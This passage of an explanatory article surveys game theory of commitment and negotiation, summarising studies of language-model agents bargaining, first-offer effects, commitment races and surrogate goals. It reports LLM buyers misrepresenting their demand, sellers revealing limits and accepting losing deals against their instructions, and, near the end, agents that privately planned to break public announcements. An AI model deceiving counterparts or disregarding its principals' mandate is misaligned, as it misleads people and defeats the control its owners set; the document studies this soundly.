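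More data would not necessarily help him. In a variant of this example, he eventually works out which game they are playing but still can't get the leader's payoff in any equilibrium, because she would have behaved differently if he were going to use what he learned from her behaviour to take the lead. He could get that payoff if he learned the same facts from an outside source that became accurate over time.

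When neither party starts with perfect information, the one that starts better informed can lose its advantage during play. In one example with two possible games, a certain action earns the second player between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so he can identify the game after a single round. The first player can't learn which game it is from her payoffs, because they are the same in both. This leaves only the second player fully informed, even if the first player started with better information. An AI system with more data than its user could lose its advantage in the same way if the user learns more from their own results than the system does from its own.

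### Measuring exploitability

An agent's exploitability is how much another party can gain at its expense by adapting to its known behaviour. A designer can estimate how much the agent could lose by keeping its learning rule fixed and searching for the opponent that hurts it most, once with the agent as follower and once as leader.

The natural baseline for a learning follower's payoff is simultaneous play. In Conitzer's game, the best strategist lowers the learner's payoff by about 0.5 per round from that baseline. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's result means that no fast search can reliably find the strategist's best plan in every game, so testing a learner against the opponents a search finds gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. In zero-sum games, the learner's regret bound also provides an upper bound.

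The designer can also calculate swap regret from a log of past play, without knowing the opponent's payoffs, if they know what the agent's other actions would have earned. In the three-action game, they would find an average swap regret of 0.45, although ordinary regret was zero. A low figure shows only that past opponents didn't exploit the agent in this way. Future opponents still could, unless the algorithm guarantees low swap regret against every opponent.

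A log is less useful for a learning leader, because a follower who lies consistently can't be told apart from an honest follower with different payoffs. The designer has to list the types of follower the agent might meet and work out each one's most profitable lie. For security games, Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff against such a liar by the payoff she would have received if he had been honest, and take the worst case across the list.

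They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative, and the result depends on the size of the shift. In the guard example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives 0.5/0.75, or 67%, for that attacker, while adding 10 gives 97% for the same lie. The defender's loss is 0.25 in both cases, so a designer should report it too.

The choice of attacker types matters even more. In Gan and colleagues' simulations with randomly generated attackers, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. Her losses became large when the simulations also included one attacker whose interests were directly opposed to hers, because the others could then gain by imitating him. An evaluation that leaves out the type most worth imitating will make a learning leader look much safer than it is.

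## Negotiation: who makes the first offer

A buyer who opens with an offer of $400 moves first but is not a leader, because she can raise her offer to $450 if the seller refuses. Her offer would be a commitment only if the seller believed that she would never go higher. A later section covers AI agents that can bind themselves to a demand in this way.

A first offer affects a negotiation even if the opener can revise it and the other side can refuse it. Refusing it takes time. The offer may also pull later offers towards its number, which psychologists call anchoring, and it reveals something about what the opener knows or wants. The delay and anchoring tend to help the opener, while the information tends to help the other side.

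### What delay is worth to the opener

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what an opening offer is worth when delay is the only pressure to agree. In his model, two parties divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They take turns with no fixed last round. Each round of delay shrinks the value of the sum to a fraction *d* of what it was. This fraction measures patience, so a party with a patience of 0.9 loses 10% by waiting one round.

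Suppose both parties have the same patience, and let *s* be the share that the opener gets. A responder who refuses becomes the opener in the next round and gets *s* then, which is worth *ds* now. The opener therefore has to offer *ds* and has no reason to offer more:

> *s* = 1 − *ds*, so *s* = 1/(1 + *d*)

The opener gets 53% when patience, *d*, is 0.9 and 67% when it is 0.5. When *d* is zero, refusing leaves nothing to divide, so the opener gets everything, as if she had committed to a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

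*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes this outcome as the game's unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each side's plan must be a best response at every stage. Without that condition, almost any split could be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below 90% and the opener believes it, offering 90% is a best response. But a responder with a patience of 0.9 would accept an offer of 80%, because waiting is worth only 47%.

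If the parties differ in patience, the same reasoning gives:

> opener's share = (1 − responder's patience) / (1 − opener's patience × responder's patience)

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share if buyer opens | Buyer's share if seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 67% | 66% |

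When both sides have a patience of 0.9, the buyer gains about 5 percentage points by making the first offer. The buyer gains 78 points from being the more patient side (0.9 against 0.4) rather than the less patient one.

The last row is probably closest to software agents, which can exchange offers in seconds and lose very little by waiting another round. Making the first offer then adds less than one percentage point to a party's share. The buyer still gets two thirds because she loses half as much as the seller by waiting, and that ratio affects the split however small the losses are.

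A known deadline can put the party that opens at a disadvantage. If the talks end after ten rounds, the party that responded to the first offer makes the last one and could then demand everything. If both sides have a patience of 0.9, working backwards from that last offer gives the opener only 34%.

### First offers between people

Negotiators have long been advised to let the other side make the first offer. The usual reason, given in the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The First-Offer Dilemma in Negotiations*, is that a negotiator who goes first may reveal how much the deal is worth to her and give up part of the range in which both sides could agree.

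Experiments mostly show the opposite. *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*, a meta-analysis by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, people who made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, a summary of the research for managers, this means the first mover comes out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations.

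How much people asked for seems to have mattered more than whether they asked first. The correlation between the first offer and the final agreement was 0.62, and ambitious first offers led to better outcomes than moderate ones about 75% of the time. But agreement values exclude negotiations that ended without a deal, and an ambitious first offer may also drive the other side away.

Anchoring was strongest when people negotiated over few issues. *The Remarkable Robustness of the First-Offer Effect* reports that the effect came from issues where one side's gain was the other's loss, not from those where both could gain. First offers changed how people divided the value without changing the total. The same research found that making the first offer helped negotiators with less power too.

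Preparation may matter more than who makes the first offer. According to ESMT Berlin's *What makes a first offer successful in negotiations* (2025), the advantage goes to people who open and are well prepared. A buyer who doesn't know that the seller would accept $300 may open at $350, and she can hardly lower her offer afterward.

### Whether opening helps a language model

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the largest experiment that varies who makes the first offer. It ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba that were current in 2025 or earlier. One agent bought goods from the other for resale at $60 a unit, and each unit cost the seller $30 to make. The two agents had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Demand averaged either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knew which. The agents took turns for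 up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree.

The prompts gave both agents the profit formulas, each side's patience, and the information that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. The models therefore had good reason to treat the first offer as an advantage.

Making the first offer had almost no effect. In the main experiment, where each model negotiated against a copy of itself, buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they went first and 52.8% when they responded. Individual deals varied so widely that this gap could easily be chance. The gap is about 0.04 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect in the human studies.

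This is hard to judge against theory. In Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium, the buyer gains about 4 points by making the first offer. But the benchmark appears to ignore the ten-round limit, because its average for buyers who open matches Rubinstein's formula for bargaining with no last round. If the agents had reasoned backwards from round ten, and both had known the demand, the buyer would have lost about 4 points by opening.

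The opening offers predicted the final terms, especially when the buyer made the offer. The table gives the correlations between the first offer and the final contract.

| | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, all deals | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Quantity, high demand only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Quantity, low demand only | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Payment, all deals | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Payment, high demand only | 0.69 | 0.73 |
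| Payment, low demand only | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Most of the gap between buyers and sellers in the top row comes from buyers knowing their own demand, not from being better at anchoring. Buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and those with low demand at 42, and both groups ended up near their opening figures because those were close to the most profitable quantities. Sellers couldn't tell the two groups apart and opened at about 60, which was too low for high-demand buyers and too high for low-demand ones. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlations are similar whoever opens.

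Even these smaller correlations don't prove that the first number moved the others towards it. A model that opens by asking for a high payment as seller may also concede slowly, and both habits would show up in the final price.

A buyer who opens also reveals her demand, which is the traditional reason not to open. This doesn't seem to have hurt these buyers on average, since they got no less when they opened. Some buyers tried to hide their demand. Another language model classified each buyer's messages and private reasoning. By its classification, buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand in 14% of their turns, while buyers with low demand pretended the opposite in 1%.

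### Prices, reversals and leaked limits

A smaller test gives the first offer more weight. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had agents haggle over a camera in a benchmark called AgoraBench. The seller opened at either $550 or $520, or the buyer opened. These were the average prices paid:

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
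|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15, which is evidence of anchoring because the experimenters set the opening price. Letting the buyer open lowered the final price by a further $10 to $21 for two of the models but raised it by about $10 for the third. Oh and colleagues see a potential first-mover advantage, and the results support no stronger claim because they cover only three old models, one of which showed the opposite effect.

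In the same study, a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, offered $480, then $475, then $450, before returning to $480 and settling. The seller had no reason to treat any of these offers as firm.

Some negotiation protocols forbid negotiators from taking back a concession. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament for freight prices in which each side's offers could move only towards the other side's. An offer under this rule is a commitment in one direction, because a shipper who has offered $1,000 can later offer more but not less. An overgenerous opening offer therefore costs more than it would in ordinary haggling. The tournament can't show whether making the first offer is an advantage, because the shippers always went first.

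In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people negotiate the price of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more, but neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models, each negotiating against itself, settled on prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

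This may be partly because sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. Once a buyer knows the seller will accept $225,000, it matters little who made the first offer.

Shah and colleagues also report that models playing buyers "anchored" at $225,000, and people near the midpoint. These figures are probably not opening offers, although Shah and colleagues sometimes describe them that way. The typical anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, so if these were opening offers, the two sides would have had nothing to negotiate. The figures come from a curve fitted to each side's whole series of offers, and are better read as the level around which those offers moved.

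### Sellers racing to reach a shopping assistant

Being first matters a great deal in one experiment, but there the sellers compete with each other to reach the buyer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where assistant agents shop on behalf of customers and service agents sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with some of them, receives proposals and pays for one.

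All the models favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

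The harm from accepting the first proposal depends on how much the proposals differed. In a related test of whether assistants prefer businesses at the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal and saved time. Taking it would be a mistake only if a better proposal was likely to follow.

In another experiment, customers' total gains fell when assistants received 100 search results instead of three. They fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's customers lost the least even though it was one of the models most inclined to accept the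 first proposal.

If real assistants behave like this, sellers will invest in answering quickly before they invest in better offers. Customers can defend themselves simply by telling the assistant to collect several proposals before paying for any.

### The mandate behind the offers

That instruction would be part of the assistant's mandate, meaning the goals, limits and attitude to delay that a person or firm gives its agent. The mandate usually matters more than the first offer because it governs the whole negotiation, including what the agent opens with, how fast it concedes and what it refuses. An opening offer lasts only until the next one, and the other side loses almost nothing by refusing it when another round takes seconds.

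Liang and Xu's results fit this. They estimated how much four features of the experiment contributed to differences in how the agents split the gains. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the four features could explain, the models' capability for 8%, the buyer's demand for 2%, and who made the first offer for almost none.

The 90% figure is patience's share of the variation explained by the four features, which together explained only about 15% of the total variation between deals. The features did not include the company that made the model, which mattered a lot. The figure also depends on the range of patience tested, which was 0.4 to 0.9. A narrower range would have given patience a smaller share.

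The next table compares the buyer's share at each combination of patience with Liang and Xu's benchmark.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Benchmark | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |

Changing the buyer's patience from one extreme to the other moved her share by 31 points, while making the first offer moved it by about 1 point. But the models responded to patience much less than the benchmark predicted and stayed closer to an even split. Raising the buyer's patience from 0.7 to 0.9 should have doubled her share, but it made no difference.

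### A better agent or a different one

A firm also chooses which model will carry out its mandate. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment that Liang and Xu describe, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings with no human involved in the bargaining. The more capable agents got higher prices when selling and lower prices when buying.

Liang and Xu found the same within OpenAI's models. The buyer got 35% of the gains when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52% when they swapped roles. GPT-5.2 also held out slightly longer as a seller. The 17-point difference in the buyer's share is far more than either agent could have gained by making the first offer.

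The advantage did not carry over reliably between companies. Against copies of themselves, OpenAI's models gave the buyer 40% of the gains on average, Google's 50% and Alibaba's 70%. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from the other two companies, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% when it bought from its two rivals. Gemini's first offers typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gains, whereas Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a modest margin to its costs. This resembles the finding that, among humans, how ambitious a first offer is matters more than when it is made, although these models also differed in many other ways.

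Closing a deal is also no longer much of a test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 agents bargain with a simulated counterpart whose hidden limits and behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. The leading models nearly always reached an agreement when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gains they captured.

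Weaker models may fail to carry out their mandate. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the cheapest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of deals, although the prompts forbade it. One buyer offered $2,400 for goods that it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and its reasoning described this as a small profit. The strongest models never accepted a losing contract. Shah and colleagues gave their small models information about how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were, but this had little effect on the models' behavior. In the version with full details of the house, agents running on GPT-4o-mini settled at a median price of $225,000 whether the buyer or the seller had the stronger position.

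Developers can also build in a strategy without a prompt. In the freight tournament, nine open language models of up to 72 billion parameters faced engines designed for the task. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest engines and won none. One of those engines calculates which price has the best expected result, and the other learned to imitate a stronger negotiator's offers. One language model reached a deal in only 2.5% of cases because it was too slow for the 90-second limit.

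### Who writes the instructions

Evidence involving people also suggests that the mandate affects results, though Liang and Xu report it only briefly. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) used the same model with instructions written by different people, and the results still differed substantially from person to person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition of 182,812 negotiations between agents prompted by 286 people, and identified the strategy in the prompt as a central driver of the results.

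Chen and Huang (2026) had people playing retailers bargain with a language model playing their supplier. The model reproduced many of the patterns seen when two people bargain, but it behaved stably only after the researchers told it what minimum profit to insist on. Such a limit is the simplest part of a mandate, and an agent without one can lose a negotiation whichever side makes the first offer.

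### Telling an agent to be patient

A firm sets its agent's patience as a number in the prompt. Liang and Xu distinguish this number from the firm's real cost of waiting. A firm that would lose 30% of a deal's value by waiting can tell its agent to act as if it would lose only 10%. In Rubinstein's model, the more patient a party appears, the more it gets, so every firm has an incentive to exaggerate its patience.

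The results only partly support this. Liang and Xu prompted the models with patience values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, always against a counterpart with a patience of 0.9. When the firm's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models in the seller role earned the most if prompted with 0.9. When the firm's true patience was 0.9, all nine sellers earned the most if prompted with the true value.

As buyers, however, five of the nine models did better when the prompt understated their true patience of 0.9. This fits the main experiment, where buyers with a patience of 0.9 got no larger a share than those with 0.7 and took longer to bargain. Depending on the model, a prompt that stated a lower patience led to more agreements, better terms or quicker deals.

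Choosing the best of the three values for each situation would have raised payoffs by an average of about 75 units for buyers and 18 for sellers. For comparison, buyers' average profits in the main experiment were at least several hundred units for each model reported individually. Both gains are probably overestimates, because Liang and Xu picked the best value after seeing the results. Their calculation therefore could not produce a loss, and some values may have come out best by luck. A firm would have to choose a value in advance for a particular model and role.

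The experiment also tested announced patience under unusually favorable conditions. Each agent's prompt stated the other side's patience as a fact, which gave the number much of the force of a commitment. The owners in the quantity market gained in a similar way by publicly setting their manager's objective before the rival chose its output. A real supplier can't normally read the buyer's prompt and has good reason to doubt what the buyer says about it. The patience number can then influence the supplier only through the offers that the buyer's agent makes and refuses, and Liang and Xu have not tested how well that works.

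## When two AI agents can both bind themselves

If a supplier could read the buyer's prompt and knew the buyer could no longer change it, the prompt would be a commitment. Governments used delegates this way long before AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that a government can make a threat believable by openly handing the decision to a military commander whose known motives would lead him to carry it out, even if the government itself might not.

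An AI agent could play the commander's part more reliably than a person. But if one side can appoint such an agent, the other side usually can too.

### How software can bind itself

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes binding oneself, which makes backing out impossible or subject to a penalty, from being believed. Freezing an agent's weights helps bind the agent but not the company that runs it, because the developer can still replace the whole model.

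An AI agent's commitment is easier to believe when the other side can read its code. Tennenholtz (2004) studied parties who each submit a program that can read the other's program before acting. Each side can then check how the other would respond to offers that nobody has made yet. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this check fails if one side can't inspect all of the code, or if the owner changes it after the inspection. Language models are also hard to check, because nobody can yet reliably predict their behaviour by reading their weights.

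A developer can also publish a policy, such as never giving in to threats, and train a model to follow it. The other side can test whether the training worked, but tests can only show that the model will probably follow the policy.

Contracts put the penalty outside the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the devices developers could connect to agents. An escrow payment can work like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes: an agent negotiating over 10 units puts slightly more than 3 into escrow and forfeits the deposit if it accepts less than 7. This works whatever the agent's weights contain, provided someone enforces the forfeit.

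### What the ability to bind costs

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to split the 10 units, and each can first bind itself to demand 7. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, and an agent that hasn't bound itself accepts the demand of one that has. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B does not bind | B binds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not bind** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A binds** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

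If the other agent binds with probability *p*, an agent earns 7(1 − *p*) on average by binding and 5 − 2*p* by holding back. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent binds 40% of the time and expects 4.2, and they collide 16% of the time. Each would get 5 if neither could bind, so having the option leaves each of them 0.8 worse off.

The cost rises quickly with the size of the demand:

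| Demand | Chance that each binds | Chance of a collision | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

These figures assume that each agent correctly judges how likely the other is to bind. If both put the chance at 30%, each expects 4.9 from binding to 7 and 4.4 from holding back, so both bind and get nothing. Neither agent miscalculates, just as neither car does when both plan as leader.

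### The race to commit

If one agent binds itself first and the other learns of it in time, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could push AI systems to commit as early as possible, before they have thought enough about what they are committing to. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents threaten others, or give in to threats, whenever they expect a better outcome from doing so. Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time.

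Both agents would benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each gains by thinking a little less than the other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

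The definitions can produce very different splits. Suppose the 10 units are computing time and B can use at most 5 of them. The Nash solution gives each agent 5. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, two thirds of their maximums of 10 and 5. If A insists on 6.67 and B on 5, each regards the other as the bully, and their demands total 11.67 units.

Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that a clever agent would see the disaster coming and wait. He replies that the agent also has a motive to hurry, so it may commit while it still knows too little. Another is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, that others would find its commitments easier to believe, and that some systems may be too powerful to retaliate against.

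His second reply relies on commitment devices that mostly don't exist yet. If nobody can verify a commitment, an agent gains little by making it early, although two agents that wrongly expect others to believe them can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo presents this argument informally and is not certain that it describes a big problem.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist the pressure by not modelling the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that a suitable rule could stop a small overlap in demands from escalating. The example also suggests that not modelling the other side isn't enough, because the two agents in the table choose without seeing each other and still collide 16% of the time.

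### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Programs that read each other's code can make conditional commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else.

The equivalent here is the program "split evenly if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise demand 7". If both agents run it, each gets 5. An agent that switched to always demanding 7 would get nothing, and one that switched to demanding 3 would get 3, so this is an equilibrium. But both owners have to pick exactly the same program. If the two versions differ by even one line, both agents demand 7 and get nothing.

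A more forgiving program demands 7 but drops the demand if the other agent has bound itself too. Two forgiving programs get 5 each, but against a firm program, which always demands 7, a forgiving one gets 3 and the firm one gets 7. Owners choosing between firm and forgiving programs therefore face the same payoffs as in the original table, and the collision rate is still 16%. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, likewise argues that an AI that will revoke its commitment when demands clash encourages the other side to make high demands.

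*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. Each owner thinks the other owner will probably submit a program that gives in to a fixed demand, so each submits a program that makes one. No meeting takes place, even though the programs could read each other perfectly.

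### Renegotiating after a collision

DiGiovanni and his co-authors propose programs that bargain as they otherwise would but check whether the result wastes value. If it does, and both programs are willing to renegotiate and name the same improvement, they adopt it.

Under certain conditions, each agent provably prefers a program that can renegotiate and that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. If two agents are dividing 10 units and neither can demand more than 7, that payoff is 3. If their demands collide, both agents take 3 and give up the remaining 4 units. Neither has a reason to collide on purpose, because giving way would also have earned it 3.

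The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, can read each other's programs exactly, and don't expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which other parties could exploit.

A guaranteed payoff of 3 is also less attractive than it sounds. The last two columns show each agent's expected payoff if both changed how often they bind themselves, and if neither did.

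| Each agent's payoff after a collision | Chance that each binds, if they adjust | Average payoff, if they adjust | Average payoff, if binding stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

Any fallback helps if the agents keep binding 40% of the time. But a fallback also makes collisions less harmful, which gives the agents less reason to hold back. With a fallback of 3, colliding is no worse than giving way, so both agents always bind and each gets 3 instead of an average of 4.2. The theorem still holds because it guarantees each party only 3.

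Two agents that renegotiate to a fallback of 5 avoid this loss, but both now always demand 7. If one of them meets an agent that binds itself 40% of the time and never renegotiates, the chance of a collision rises from 16% to 40%.

DiGiovanni's agenda compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two conditions that might prevent it. Under the first, an agent should make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. Under the second, which is stricter, it should make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. An agent that always demands 7 because it expects collisions to do little harm can meet the first condition but fail the second. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

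### Giving the delegate a different goal

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for ways to improve delegates' instructions without anyone having to predict how the delegates will bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to those instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off as before, whatever the delegates would have done.

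In one example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to claim a desert. If both send an army, each loses 3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both hold back, each gets 1. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader or nobody, and to treat a clash between leaders as a loss of 3. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make it the same way. But a clash between leaders doesn't cause a war, so each country gets 1 instead of losing 3.

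In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes its claim a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these numbers, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the change is safe if delegates ignore options that are always worse than another and play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other giving the matching one, because a country with an army gains 5 against an unarmed country, which loses 5.

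The two agents splitting 10 units could do the same by agreeing to split evenly after a collision while still bargaining as if a collision were worth nothing. Each would still bind 40% of the time and would average 5 units. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can check only afterwards, from what happened. One type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If both agents gave up the option to demand 7, each would get 5, but this would not be a safe improvement because an agent that would otherwise have won 7 would get 2 less.

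A surrogate goal can protect one side without the other side's agreement. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) suggests giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal for threats to target. Suppose each agent has 5 units in an account, and an agent demands 7 by threatening to wipe out the other's account unless it hands over 2. The payoffs are the same as before.

A's owner now makes A's agent mind losing a worthless file as much as losing the account. B's agent can threaten to delete the file instead, and A's agent hands over 2 units just as often as before. But if both agents bind themselves and carry out their threats, B's agent deletes only the file and A's owner keeps 5 units. If each agent still binds itself 40% of the time, A's average rises from 4.2 to 5 and B's stays at 4.2.

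B's agent has to know about the goal and believe it is real. It also needs a reason to threaten the file, so DiGiovanni suggests making the other agent care slightly more about this surrogate than about the real target. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle, since the two sides may not know how much more attractive one threat is than the other.

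The order of commitments can also affect how much A demands. If A's owner adopts the surrogate goal first, an agent that minds losing the file then sets the demands. The demands may be higher if the owner fixes them first, knowing that only the file will be at risk.

### A model of bargaining over time

In the examples so far, agents choose once and at the same moment. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets them commit gradually. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, will each bargain through a program. Each program takes in information about the other program and the situation, then decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The key moment in the model, T, is the first time when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

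At any time before T, an agent can take one of these actions:

- It can commit to a limit on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or to one particular program. It then tries to prove this to the other agent, which may take time.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

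After T, each program outputs a demand and a plan for what to do if the demands are incompatible. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If not, each agent carries out its plan, which could mean walking away or starting a fight.

Suppose that proof of a commitment takes a day to arrive. On Monday morning, Bob commits to a program that always demands 7. On Monday evening, Alice commits to the same program because she hasn't heard about Bob's commitment. T comes on Tuesday evening, when both proofs have arrived, and by then it is too late to avoid a collision.

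Alice could have made a partial commitment instead, such as letting a successor with a surrogate goal decide what to demand. She could also have closed the channel through which she learns of Bob's commitments. Bob would then have less reason to commit, because a commitment she doesn't know about can't lead her to accept 3. But Bob can close his channel too, and then each has to choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

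DiGiovanni offers a framework, not a theorem or a forecast. It doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or judge each other's commitments accurately, so it covers cases like the one above, where both put the chance of binding at 30%. But it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers.

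### What researchers have tried with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real and a surrogate version of a threat. In the real version of one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays for a listing. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it normally gave in to the real one.

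Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. In separate prompts, the model decides whether the threat is a surrogate, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds. The last prompt never mentions surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse just because it recognises that the threat is harmless. Fine-tuning matched the responses about equally well but had larger side effects. In scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

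The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It also tested only the target's side of the arrangement, since no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to use it.

There is less evidence on readable programs. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found both cooperation and deception when language-model agents played games where they could read each other's code. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni plans to test whether models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, but this work is at an early stage.

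Researchers know more about what models do when nothing binds them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. Making an announcement carried no penalty and did not bind the agent to follow it.

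How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but it broke its word 62% of the time in one where somebody had to volunteer to accept a smaller reward. Llama's rates ranged from 10% to 99%. When agents broke their word very often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

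Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the group. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned a third less.

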